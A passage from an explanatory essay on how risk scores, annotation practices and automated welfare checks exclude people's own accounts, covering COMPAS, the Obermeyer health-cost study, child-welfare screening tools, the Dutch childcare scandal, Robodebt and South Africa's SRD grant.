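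Group membership may also reveal little about an individual. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023) is named after the mistake of inferring a person's behaviour from a group's average. In it, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues used 111,780 labels from 5,002 annotators to train models that predict how each annotator will judge a comment's toxicity. They then added the annotators' gender, age, education or sexual orientation to the models and, as a check, also assigned people to groups at random.

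None of the real groupings improved the predictions significantly. For women, the score out of 100 was 62.23 without group information, 62.25 with their real gender and 62.41 with random groups. For men, the scores were 68.00, 67.66 and 67.63, respectively.

This is good evidence that demographic labels add little once a model has seen about 20 of a person's earlier answers. It is weaker evidence that groups do not differ, because those answers may already reflect the effects of that person's background. The researchers also did not test race, and they used a broad mixture of comments, whereas groups are more likely to differ in how they judge comments about the groups themselves. Xu and Jurgens similarly report that, in the wider literature, identity often affects judgements of toxicity but does not consistently explain disagreement on less social tasks, such as rating how similar two words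 are.

Both sides can be right about different parts of the disagreement. Random slips tend to cancel out as a project hires more annotators, so a majority vote is a sensible remedy for them, but a shared difference in knowledge does not cancel out, as the panel of 101 showed. Developers can begin to separate the two by asking the same people again later and having them explain their answers. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet reliably distinguish sincere disagreement from error, even with more than a hundred answers per conversation.

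### Who can object to a guideline?

How annotators are paid affects whether they tell developers that they think a guideline is wrong. Munir and colleagues describe studies in which annotators, especially in the Global South, hid their own cultural judgement and guessed what the client wanted because they feared that the client would refuse to pay.

The invented panel shows how strong this pressure can be. Suppose a platform pays only for answers that match the majority, and the other four annotators come from the general pool. A member of the targeted group who honestly answers "harmful" would get paid 44% of the time. Answering "not harmful" would raise that to 87%. If enough people respond to that incentive, the agreement score goes up, and the developers see less evidence of a problem with their guideline.

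Lack of time also makes it harder for workers to object. One study in the review found that unpaid work, such as searching for tasks, took up about a third of workers' time. Workers paid per item lose more money if they stop to write an objection, and they may have nobody to send it to. Some annotators now mainly check labels that a model has proposed. Munir and colleagues report that people tend to approve plausible suggestions because disagreeing takes more effort.

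The review recommends paying annotators for their time, letting them refuse a task without damaging their ratings, and involving them in writing guidelines. It also suggests keeping a log of annotators' difficult decisions for auditors to check later. Hourly pay would remove the penalty for a minority answer, but a majority vote could still discard it. To change the label, annotators would also need a way to reach someone with the authority to rewrite the guideline.

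## Risk scores: what a system is asked to predict

Developers of risk scores rarely need to pay annotators, because an institution's own records supply the labels. A hospital already knows what each patient cost, and a court can look up which defendants the police arrested again. But these records usually describe something other than what the institution wants to know.

| What the institution wants to know | What the program predicts | What else affects the record |
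|---|---|---|
| How ill a patient will be | What the patient's care will cost | Whether the patient can get to a doctor, and what the doctor orders |
| Whether a defendant will commit another crime | Whether the police will arrest the defendant again | Where the police patrol and whom they stop |
| Whether a child is in danger at home | Whether a court will remove the child | Who reports the family, and how caseworkers and judges respond |

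Each target in the middle column is a proxy that depends partly on the institution's past conduct. A model trained on such records therefore predicts both how the person will fare and how doctors, police or caseworkers will act. The person often knows why a record is misleading, but these programs, like Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model, cannot take the explanation into account.

### Predicting cost to find illness

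American health systems used the cost-predicting program mentioned earlier to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared the program's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one hospital with the patients' later costs and health. The hospital automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3% for this help, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

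At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes and anaemia than White patients with the same score. The program did not use race, and it predicted costs well. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, costs in the following year averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients, so an auditor who checked the predictions against recorded costs would have found little wrong.

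The bias came from using cost as the prediction target. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Black patients had less surgery and fewer specialist appointments, though they had more emergency care and dialysis. All the patients had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other barriers to care, including transport, work, child care, distrust of the health system and doctors' prejudices.

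The study's best-known figure is that removing the bias would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. This comes from a simulation in which the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. They used the patients' actual health in the year the program was meant to predict, which no developer could know in advance. The 46.5% therefore measures the size of the disparity and does not forecast what a new target would achieve.

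To test new targets, the researchers trained three programs in the same way and looked at the 3% of patients whom each scored highest.

| What the program predicted | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top group | Black share of the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
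| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of selected patients who were Black. The patients selected accounted for more of the total illness but less of the total cost. Whether that is an improvement depends on the purpose of the extra help. The manufacturer had a case for predicting cost, since one aim was to save money. Obermeyer and colleagues answer that these schemes mainly prevent medical emergencies, and even increase spending on things like primary care. If an insurer cared only about saving money, cost would be the actual target rather than a proxy, and a patient's objection would be to the insurer's purpose.

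A count of chronic conditions is also a proxy. People who can't get to a doctor may never be diagnosed, so the new target probably still understates their needs.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. It worked with the researchers to change only the label, so that the system predicted a mixture of health and cost. This reduced the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients, compared with white patients with the same scores, by 84%.

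Doctors could have corrected the scores, but did so only slightly. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health would have made it 26.9%. A doctor's review is evidently a weak safeguard when the score has already determined which patients the doctor considers.

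Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, want auditors to record who chose a system's objective, what alternatives those people considered and why they thought the proxy was suitable. Ragnedda and Ruiu also want affected communities to influence the objective before deployment.

### COMPAS and two ways of counting errors

COMPAS, the program that scored the prisoner Glenn Rodriguez, became the centre of the best-known dispute over fairness in risk scores. In *Machine Bias* (2016), Angwin, Larson and colleagues at the newsroom ProPublica described two people arrested for petty theft in Florida. Brisha Borden, a Black 18-year-old with a juvenile record, had picked up a child's bicycle and scooter and dropped them when a woman objected. She scored 8 out of 10. Vernon Prater, a White 41-year-old, had shoplifted tools and had previously served five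 years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery. He scored 3. Two years later Borden had no new charges, and Prater was in prison for breaking into a warehouse.

Two cases prove little, so the reporters also followed 7,214 defendants for two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the counts, treating a score of 5 or more as higher risk and a new arrest as reoffending.

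| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, arrested again | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher risk, not arrested again | 805 | 349 |
| Low risk, arrested again | 532 | 461 |
| Low risk, not arrested again | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Predictive value | 63.0% | 59.1% |

The predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the outcome, or 100% minus the false discovery rate. Among people the police did not rearrest, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as White defendants to have received a higher-risk score.

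Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, rejected the charge of bias. Its *Response to ProPublica*, published under its later name, equivant, objects that the reporters' statistics ignored the groups' different base rates. Northpointe pointed instead to the predictive values, which are similar for both groups, so a higher-risk score means much the same thing whatever the defendant's race. Both sides counted correctly, but ProPublica measured how many of the people who were not arrested again had been given high scores, while Northpointe measured how many of the people with high scores were arrested again.

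ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* adds the likelihood ratio, which it describes as independent of the base rate. The ratio compares how common a higher-risk score is among people who reoffend and people who don't. It was 1.6 for Black defendants and 2.2 for White defendants. ProPublica concluded that a White defendant with a higher-risk score is more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one, but in its own counts, 59% of White defendants with such a score reoffended, compared with 63% of Black defendants. The ratios do show that a higher-risk score should change a judge's prior estimate less for a Black defendant than for a White one.

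*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had also made a mistake in assembling its sample, which left it with too large a share of reoffenders. Correcting this lowers the overall two-year reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The base rates and predictive values in the table are therefore too high, but the false positive and false negative rates hardly change, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

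### What Chouldechova's identity rules out

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why the two sides could not both get what they wanted. If *p* is the base rate, PPV the predictive value, and FPR and FNR the false positive and false negative rates, then:

FPR = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

The invented clinic from the first section shows why this happens. In district A, the model flagged 360 of the 400 people with iron deficiency. A predictive value of 75% means one false flag for every three correct ones, so it also flagged 120 of the 600 healthy people, or 20%. District B had half as many people with the deficiency, so at the same rates the model falsely flagged only 60 of the 800 healthy people, or 7.5%.

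If two groups have different base rates, and a tool makes some correct flags and some false ones in each, its predictive value, false positive rate and false negative rate cannot all be equal across the groups, though any two of them can be. All three can be equal if the tool never flags anyone wrongly, because its predictive value is then 100% and its false positive rate is zero for both groups.

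The identity proves that some gap in error rates must remain if predictive values are equal, but it does not determine which gap is fair, so developers have to choose which inequality to accept. They could keep predictive values equal for Black and White defendants and also equalise the false positive rates, but Chouldechova calculates that COMPAS would then miss about 70% of the Black defendants who were arrested again. They could instead equalise both error rates by setting a different cut-off for each race. Flagged defendants would then have a different probability of rearrest depending on their race, and two people with the same score could be treated differently. Chouldechova thinks that unequal predictive values may be the best choice in some cases, and shows that allowing even a small difference gives developers much more freedom to bring the error rates closer together.

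The identity also cannot show whether the recorded base rates are accurate. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people each include 400 who commit another crime, but the police arrest 300 of those in the first group and only 200 in the second. A tool flags 300 people in the first group, of whom the police arrest 180, and 200 people in the second, of whom they arrest 120. By the arrest records, the predictive value is 60% and the false negative rate is 40% in both groups, but the false positive rates are 17% and 10%. Under the identity, this difference follows from the recorded base rates of 30% and 20%. The identity holds for any set of counts, accurate or not, so it cannot reveal that both groups reoffended at the same rate of 40%.

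Chouldechova acknowledges this limitation. In the FBI figures the paper cites, police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so some people with no recorded reoffence had probably reoffended. If police catch one group's offenders more often, fairness tests based on arrests will be misleading. The recorded difference between Black and White defendants may still reflect a real difference in offending. Settling that would require evidence beyond arrest records, such as surveys that ask people about crimes they have committed or suffered.

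### When patrols follow recorded crime

Police also use predictions to decide where to patrol, and those patrols can change the data used for the next prediction. Obermeyer and colleagues note that the programs used for this predict measured crime, which partly reflects how closely police watch a group.

An invented example shows how a feedback loop can develop. Two districts, North and South, each have 100 crimes a week. The city has ten patrols, and each patrol records about four crimes wherever it goes. In the first week the city divides the patrols evenly, but by chance they record slightly more crime in North. A program then predicts that the district with more recorded crime will have more crime the next week, so the city moves one patrol from South to North.

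| Week | Patrols in North | Patrols in South | Crimes recorded in North | Crimes recorded in South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 22 | 18 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 24 | 16 |
| 3 | 7 | 3 | 28 | 12 |
| 4 | 8 | 2 | 32 | 8 |
| 5 | 9 | 1 | 36 | 4 |
| 6 | 10 | 0 | 40 | 0 |

By the sixth week, the records show no crime in South. Every week, the program has correctly predicted which district would have more recorded crime, so it would score perfectly when tested against those records.

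The result depends on the rule for moving patrols. If the city divided patrol time in proportion to the previous week's records, North would get 55% of it and the records would show 22 and 18 again. The chance difference from one week would become permanent but would not grow. If residents of each district reported another 30 crimes a week regardless of where patrols went, the proportional rule would bring the districts back to nearly equal patrols within a few weeks. The rule that moves one patrol each week to the district with more recorded crime would still send all ten to North.

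Real patrols may deter crime, and residents who distrust the police may stop calling them, so the example cannot show how strong the loop is in any city. It does show that more data of the same kind would not reveal the mistake. The example also applies to COMPAS, because a defendant who lives in North is more likely to be arrested for the same conduct than one who lives elsewhere, and a program that predicts arrest will rate that defendant as higher risk.

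### Child-welfare screening in Allegheny County

Since August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used a risk score from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help staff decide which reports about children to investigate. The tool applies mainly to allegations of neglect, because state law already requires the county to investigate reports of abuse. It estimates the chance that a court will order a child's removal from home within two years. Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) treats such an order as the sign of a serious safety problem.

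Removal is a more demanding standard than another call to the hotline, because a judge has to approve it. But it is still a decision by officials, who can remove a child who was safe or leave an unsafe child at home.

The tool uses birth records and records of earlier reports, courts, jail and other county services, but it does not use race. It scores each child from 1 to 20 and shows the screener the household's highest score. If that score is above 17 and a child is 16 or younger, the county investigates unless a supervisor approves a decision not to. Investigators do not see the score, so it cannot sway their judgement directly. But an investigation adds to the family's record, which the tool will use if someone reports the family again.

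The political scientist Virginia Eubanks argued in *Automating Inequality* (2018) that the tool treats poverty as bad parenting. Families who rely on public services have many records in county databases, while those who pay for private therapy or a nanny have almost none. A mother who sought help from the county for an addiction has no way to add to the tool's data that she was trying to protect her children.

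The fullest defence is *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026). Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped develop the tool. The paper cites evidence that poverty raises the risk of maltreatment, which would make signs of poverty informative. That supports using them in prediction, but it leaves open whether a poor family needs an investigator or money.

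They argue mainly by comparing the tool with what came before. Screeners already had access to most of the same records, but they got little guidance from the county on how to use them and never learned what happened to the families. In 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019, staff were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child than one involving a White child. After the county introduced the tool, the gap shrank by 3.3 points, or about 31%. Among the highest-risk reports, where investigation became the default, it shrank by 6 points.

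The gap in removals within three months also fell. In the researchers' preferred analysis, which used abuse reports as a comparison group, it fell by 1.7 points, about half the earlier gap, though this estimate is significant only at the 10% level. The overall gap in investigations widened again in later years, but the improvement among high-risk reports lasted.

Rittenhouse and colleagues then ask whether the decisions became more accurate. They count a report that staff dismissed as a miss if a child went into foster care within six months. Misses fell by 22% for White children and 11% for Black children. Investigations that confirmed no allegation fell by 18% for both groups.

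These are substantial gains if removals and confirmed allegations are good evidence of danger. But both are decisions by the same child-protection system, and removal is almost exactly what the tool predicts. If caseworkers remove Black children too readily, a tool that predicts their decisions will look accurate. The researchers acknowledge that they do not know the benefits and drawbacks of an investigation and use substitutes for them.

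### What caseworkers do with a score

A score affects a family only if staff act on it. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyses recorded discussions of 207 reports in Douglas County, Colorado. The county's tool, like Allegheny's, gives a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child will be removed from home within two years. The county randomly chose which teams could see the score and told those teams to discuss each report before looking at it.

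Caseworkers welcomed scores that matched their decision and largely ignored those in the middle of the range. One called a 12 "a very neutral number". The screen also showed the predicted chance of removal for each score, but caseworkers did not discuss it. Even the highest score, 20, meant only a 35% chance of removal, so about two-thirds of children with that score were expected to stay at home.

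When a score contradicted their judgement, caseworkers usually dismissed it, saying that it gave too much weight to a family's history or missed something recent, such as a divorce. They had a point, because the tool used 460 pieces of information but nothing from the current report. Some also wrongly assumed that it used parents' criminal records. A score changed only two decisions, both towards looking further into the report.

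The recordings come from one county soon after it introduced the tool, and the caseworkers knew that researchers would study the recordings. Still, they show why giving staff the final decision does not fully solve epistemic exclusion, because a caseworker may not believe a family's explanation that the score leaves out. The caseworkers knew about custody arrangements, local services and what counts as normal behaviour at different ages, none of which the score could capture. But they also trusted police officers and health workers while repeatedly doubting young children and divorcing parents, though some of those doubts may have been reasonable.

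### Are scores better than unaided judgement?

Defenders of risk scores can accept many of these criticisms and still argue that people do worse without the scores. Chouldechova cites a large literature in which statistical tools tend to predict more accurately than professionals, and warns against abandoning them because of bad headlines. It is fair to compare a score with the decisions an institution would make without it, which can be inconsistent and prejudiced.

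Recent evidence from child welfare mostly supports the defenders of risk scores. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 4,752 children's referrals in Northampton County. When supervisors could see a score, children at the highest predicted risk received more services and more foster-care placements, with little change for the others. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no evidence that racial disparities widened. *Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact* (Eiermann, 2024) found that across 121 counties in eight states, adopting such tools reduced confirmed maltreatment among investigated children by about 1%, mainly among lower-risk, Black and Hispanic children. This result is harder to interpret, because a fall in confirmations could mean less maltreatment or fewer families wrongly judged.

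The most persuasive test would use an outcome that the agency does not control. Rittenhouse and colleagues describe a randomised trial by Grimon and Mills in which giving child-protection workers access to a score reduced the number of children who went to hospital with injuries. Hospital admissions measure harm imperfectly, but they do not depend on a caseworker's opinion of the parents. The Broward County data contain no comparable evidence that COMPAS identifies dangerous people rather than people whom the police will arrest.

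Even a proven gain in accuracy would not settle whether a score excludes anyone. Hotline staff usually decide whether to investigate before anyone has heard the parents' side, so adding a score at that stage does not deprive them of a hearing. Parents could still have a say in what the tool predicts and which records it uses. A parole board, by contrast, can question the prisoner, and a good record of predicting arrests is not enough reason to trust a score over the prisoner's answers.

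## Automated public services: when a claimant's own account does not count

A benefits agency may have millions of claims to check every month, so many agencies let a program check them first and hear from the claimant afterwards, if at all. The program compares each claim with tax or bank records, or gives it a risk score. If the records don't match the claim, or the score is high, the agency presumes the claim is wrong and leaves the claimant to prove it is right. The agency often doesn't reveal which record or calculation it relied on, so the claimant has to guess what to disprove.

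An agency can check claims against records without excluding anyone. Claimants sometimes lie or make mistakes, so the agency has good reason to ask about a discrepancy. It needs a much better reason to act on the discrepancy before the claimant has answered, and even a fairly accurate check may not provide one. Suppose 200 of 10,000 claimants are receiving money they are not entitled to. A program correctly flags 160 of them and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,800, which is 490 people. It classifies almost 95% of claimants correctly, yet three-quarters of the people it flags have done nothing wrong. A flag raises the chance of a wrong payment from 2% to about 25%, which is enough to justify calling the claimant but not sending a debt notice.

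### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents a childcare allowance in advance and checks the costs afterwards. Parents must pay part of the cost themselves. For years, the authority interpreted the law as allowing it to reclaim the whole allowance if parents could not document their full share, and the country's highest administrative court agreed. If a family received €8,000 towards a €10,000 bill but could document only €1,500 of its €2,000 share, the authority could reclaim all €8,000. The court abandoned this interpretation in October 2019.

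Families came under suspicion in two main ways. A model trained on earlier applications scored new ones for the risk of error, and officials reviewed those with the highest scores. One of the model's risk factors was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority ruled in 2020 that using nationality this way was unlawful and discriminatory. Foreign parents needed a right of residence to qualify, but the tax authority could have checked that without treating every foreigner as a higher risk. Separately, and without needing a model, a fraud team investigated childcare agencies that it suspected and stopped payments to their clients as a group. In another investigation, officials who suspected some Ghanaian applicants searched for everyone with Ghanaian nationality.

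Parents who objected got little help. The national ombudsman found in 2017 that the tax authority had stopped payments to more than 200 families who had used one agency, without first establishing that each family had done anything wrong. When parents later asked for their files, some received pages of blacked-out text. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the officials who reviewed high-scoring applications could not see why the model had given the score.

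A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and blamed parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority. The government resigned the next month. The state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

Nationality helps explain which families had to produce receipts, but not why one missing receipt could ruin them. Families selected by a model with no information about nationality would still have faced the same all-or-nothing procedure. It is also unclear how many families faced that procedure because of the model and how many because of the fraud team.

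### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme began as a pilot in 2015 to recover supposed overpayments of benefits going back to 2010–11. Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered longer periods, often a whole year. If the tax office's figure didn't match what someone had reported, and the person didn't explain the difference, the welfare department spread that figure evenly over the fortnights it covered and treated the result as what the person had earned while on benefits.

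An invented example shows how this creates a debt. A student is out of work for the first half of the year and claims benefits for 13 fortnights. She then finds a job, stops claiming and earns $26,000 by the end of the year. Under simplified rules, the benefit is $500 a fortnight, minus 50 cents for each dollar above $150 that she earns in that fortnight.

| | What happened | After averaging |
|---|---|---|
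| Income in each fortnight on benefits | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due each fortnight | $500 | $75 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | $6,500 | $975 |
| Benefit paid | $6,500 | $6,500 |
| Supposed debt | $0 | $5,525 |

The student's reports and the tax office's total are both correct. The only error is the department's assumption that she earned the same amount every fortnight. Someone who claims all year can have the same problem. Under these rules, a casual worker who earns $2,000 in alternate fortnights and nothing in the others is due $6,500 over the year, but averaging reduces that to $1,950 and produces a debt of $4,550. The method is reliable only for people with steady earnings. ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts* describes a study by Peter Whiteford, a social security expert, who said researchers had long known that many people on benefits do not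 have steady earnings.

Before Robodebt, compliance officers examined the file and could ask employers for information before deciding whether there was a debt. The scheme reversed this, according to an extract from the Royal Commission's report that Self-Employed Australia reproduces. The department could now act on the tax figure without confirmation, and recipients had to supply details that contradicted it or face an automatic debt and potentially a 10% penalty. The student would have to find proof, perhaps five years later, of the dates on which she had earned nothing.

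Many people objected, and some won. But Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the scheme continued despite numerous tribunal decisions against averaging. Those first-level decisions were unpublished and were not binding in other cases. The department did not appeal its losses to the higher level, where a published ruling might have embarrassed it, so each claimant's win cancelled one debt but did not stop the use of averaging.

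Deanna Amato's test case ended the practice in 2019. The government agreed to the Federal Court's orders after accepting that averaged tax data alone could not establish her debt, as BTW Media explains, although news reports often say that the court ruled the scheme unlawful in a contested case. By then the scheme had raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. It had collected more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, as The New Daily (2023) reported. In 2020 the government zeroed every debt that relied on averaging.

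The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found in 2023 that the department's averaging was neither accurate nor lawful, and called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. In June 2026 a judge approved a further A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 people. That brought the scheme's cost to the government above A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026).

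### South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant

South Africa introduced its Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for working-age adults with little or no money. It pays R370 (about US$23) a month. Since April 2022 people have had to apply online. A program checks each applicant against government databases covering home affairs, unemployment insurance, student aid and tax, and checks with the bank whether the applicant received more than the R624 limit that month.

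Both checks produce predictable errors. The databases still list people whose unemployment insurance or student aid has ended, so these people seem to have support they no longer receive. The bank check counts every deposit as income, including one-off gifts and money the applicant is holding for someone else. A woman who collected R700 from her neighbours for a funeral would lose that month's grant, even though the bank's figure was correct.

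She could easily explain this, but the appeal rules forbade her to submit any evidence that she had not included in her application, and the online form did not let her add any. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that, at the latest hearing, the organisations challenging the system put the database error rate at 33% and the share of appeals rejected at 99%. The high rejection rate is poor evidence that the original decisions were sound, because an appeal that repeats the same check on the same data will almost always give the same answer.

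The leading judgment is the High Court of South Africa's *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025). The claimants cited a 2021 research report which estimated that the agency had rejected 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people because of outdated records. Both sides accepted that the databases were unreliable. The state conceded that the appeal process was too narrow, but argued that applicants should keep their details in the databases up to date. Judge Leonard Twala called this argument absurd because the databases belong to the government.

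Twala struck down the online-only rule and both automated checks. The judge also deleted the word "not" from the regulation, which allowed new evidence on appeal, and defined income as money that a person receives regularly from work, business or investments. The new definition matters as much as the change to appeals, because under the old one the woman with the funeral money would have been disqualified even if the data had been perfect.

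The judge accepted that a scheme of this size needs protection against fraud, and upheld the form's questions about how applicants support themselves. But the judge also concluded that the state used the checks to exclude eligible people and save money, noting that the government estimated that 18.3 million people qualified but budgeted for only 10.5 million. The Treasury denied any such purpose. The budget gap does not prove intent, but the state never gave a convincing reason for relying on databases that it knew to be wrong.

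Some people lose grants because the eligibility rules change, not because the process is automated. In Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), the legal scholar Mark Gaffley attributes a drastic fall in successful applications to the digital process. Approvals did drop from 10.9 million to 5.6 million between March and April 2022, but new regulations also cut the income limit from R595 to R350 (it rose to R624 later that year), so clerks using paper forms would have turned away many of the same people.

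The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. The state argued that about 15 million people are on the system and that replacing automated processing with human intervention would cause "administrative paralysis" (Damons, 2026, *South Africa*). One judge asked why people who could not afford a phone could not get help at the agency's offices. *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026) reports that the court had not ruled by 25 November and that the government was holding back its plan for a permanent basic income support scheme until the ruling. About 8 million people receive the grant.

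### AI or administration?

Robodebt matched two sets of records and did some division, but it used no machine learning. South Africa's program looks up names and compares deposits with a limit, and the High Court's judgment does not describe anything that learns from data. The Dutch tax authority did use a learning model, but a harsh legal rule and human investigators caused much of the harm.

Gaffley treats the South African case as a warning about AI, because many AI systems will become part of automated procedures like this one. That is a sensible reason to study it, but these cases are mainly evidence about administration. They show agencies giving records too much credibility and people too little, which officials using paper files could also do. The concept of epistemic exclusion applies to how an institution treats someone's account, whatever technology it uses.

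Machine learning can make it harder for a claimant to show that a decision is wrong. Anyone with old payslips and a calculator could find the mistake in Robodebt, but a score that combines hundreds of variables, as Rotterdam's did, may contain no single step that the claimant can show to be false. However, agencies often use such scores only to choose whose claim to check, and an official can still listen to the claimant before deciding. A machine-learning model followed by a fair hearing would wrong fewer people than a simple calculation with no fair hearing.

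### Britain's models for Universal Credit

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions is running a live test of a model that selects Universal Credit claims for review. Universal Credit is the main benefit for working-age people on low incomes. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported in November that staff would make all the decisions, and that researchers had warned of disadvantages for some claimants. Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* explains that these reviews can find that a claimant is receiving too much, too little or the right amount, or that there may be fraud.

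A month earlier, the MP Ben Spencer had asked the department how many claims AI had referred for investigation since 2023, how many of those referrals staff had upheld, and how the rates differed by characteristics such as age, sex and race. In UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the department answered that it does not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation", and gave none of the figures. The word "directly" means the answer does not rule out a model that picks claims for review, some of which staff then refer to investigators, so the answer is compatible with the test. But an MP who read only the answer would not have learned that a model might affect who comes under suspicion.

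The department had already encountered the problem Spencer asked about when it used machine learning to flag suspicious requests for advance payments of Universal Credit. An internal assessment, obtained by the Public Law Project and made public in December 2024, found disparities in the model's selections by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The department considered it reasonable to keep using the model because a person made the final decision.

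That defence overlooks the effect of the review itself. In Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026), a claimant describes the effect of repeated reviews by a department that knew of her history of suicidal thoughts. Her account suggests that being selected for review can hurt someone even if the reviewer finds nothing wrong, though one account cannot show how common such harm is or how well the new model works. If a model sends some groups to review more often without good reason, those groups still go through the extra reviews, even if the final decisions are fair.

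### The case for automated checks

Governments defend these systems partly by pointing to losses of public money. The British department aims to save £14.6 billion from fraud, error and debt by the end of the 2030–31 financial year. It puts benefit fraud at 2.2%, a small share of a very large budget. South Africa's Treasury argues that its means are limited and that checks reserve the grant for the neediest. It told the appeal court that the changes the claimants want could cost between R93 billion and R139 billion a year, though most of that would pay for a larger grant and a higher income limit rather than fairer checks.

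Losses justify a check only if the check finds them. The Royal Commission called Robodebt's projected savings unreal, and a briefing from Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet says the evidence before the commission showed that welfare fraud was minuscule. The British savings target also combines fraud with honest mistakes, including the British welfare department's own, which need different treatment from fraud. A claimant who misunderstood a form has no reason to hide anything and can often clear up the problem in a conversation.

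Governments also argue that staff review protects claimants. It can, if reviewers can see why the program flagged a case, have time to hear the claimant and face no penalty for disagreeing with the program. The Dutch officials could not see the program's reasons, and the caseworkers in Colorado who could overrule a score still doubted some families' explanations.

The best argument for using models to select people for investigation is that officials also select unfairly. The Dutch fraud team searched by nationality without an algorithm, and in Allegheny County the racial gap in child-welfare investigations narrowed after the county introduced a risk score. An auditor can count whom a model selects and test it on other cases, which is much harder to do with an official's hunch.

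This advantage disappears if the agency does not keep or release the evidence. Amnesty International studied fraud detection at Denmark's welfare agency, where one model looks for people who falsely claim to be single, partly by scoring "atypical" living arrangements. These could include several generations of a migrant family in one home. GIJN's *How We Did It*, Amnesty's account of the investigation, reports that the agency refused full access to its code and data, saying that the data was too sensitive and that details of the models would help fraudsters. The agency also said it held no demographic data on the people its models flagged and overwrote past high-risk classifications. The Danish authorities dispute parts of Amnesty's findings, but without those records neither side can show whether the models discriminate.

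### Notice, reasons, a hearing and someone able to overrule

A legal remedy existed long before these systems. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the United States Supreme Court held that a state must give welfare recipients notice, reasons and a hearing with an impartial official before ending their payments. In Robodebt, the reasons alone could have exposed the error. If the student's letter had said, "You earned $26,000 this year, so we have assumed that you earned $1,000 in every fortnight, including those when you claimed benefits," she would have seen the mistake immediately.

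Agencies would find it harder to give reasons for a learned score. An agency could list the variables that raised the score, such as the claimant's age and two recent changes of address, but both may be true, which would leave the claimant nothing to rebut. A better rule would let a score start an inquiry but never count as evidence in it. The agency would then have to find an ordinary fact, such as an undeclared job, and put that to the claimant. This would also address most of the Danish agency's worry about fraudsters, because it could keep some details of how it selects cases secret and still tell each accused person exactly what they are supposed to have done.

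The hearing must come before the payment stops, because people who need R370 a month for food cannot wait for an appeal. It must also allow new evidence. South Africa's state lawyers told the appeal court that wrongly excluded applicants could appeal and have their information corrected, but that would require an appeal that accepts new evidence, which the old regulation ruled out.

Employing staff who can overrule the program costs money, but less than the phrase "administrative paralysis" suggests. Staff would need to process only the people who contest a refusal, not all 15 million. If a million people did so every month and each case took 15 minutes, the work would take 250,000 hours a month, or about 1,700 full-time staff. For comparison, Britain is adding up to 3,000 people to its counter-fraud teams. This is only a rough guide, because South Africa is a poorer country and real cases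 might take much longer, but it suggests that the state should estimate the cost before rejecting the option.

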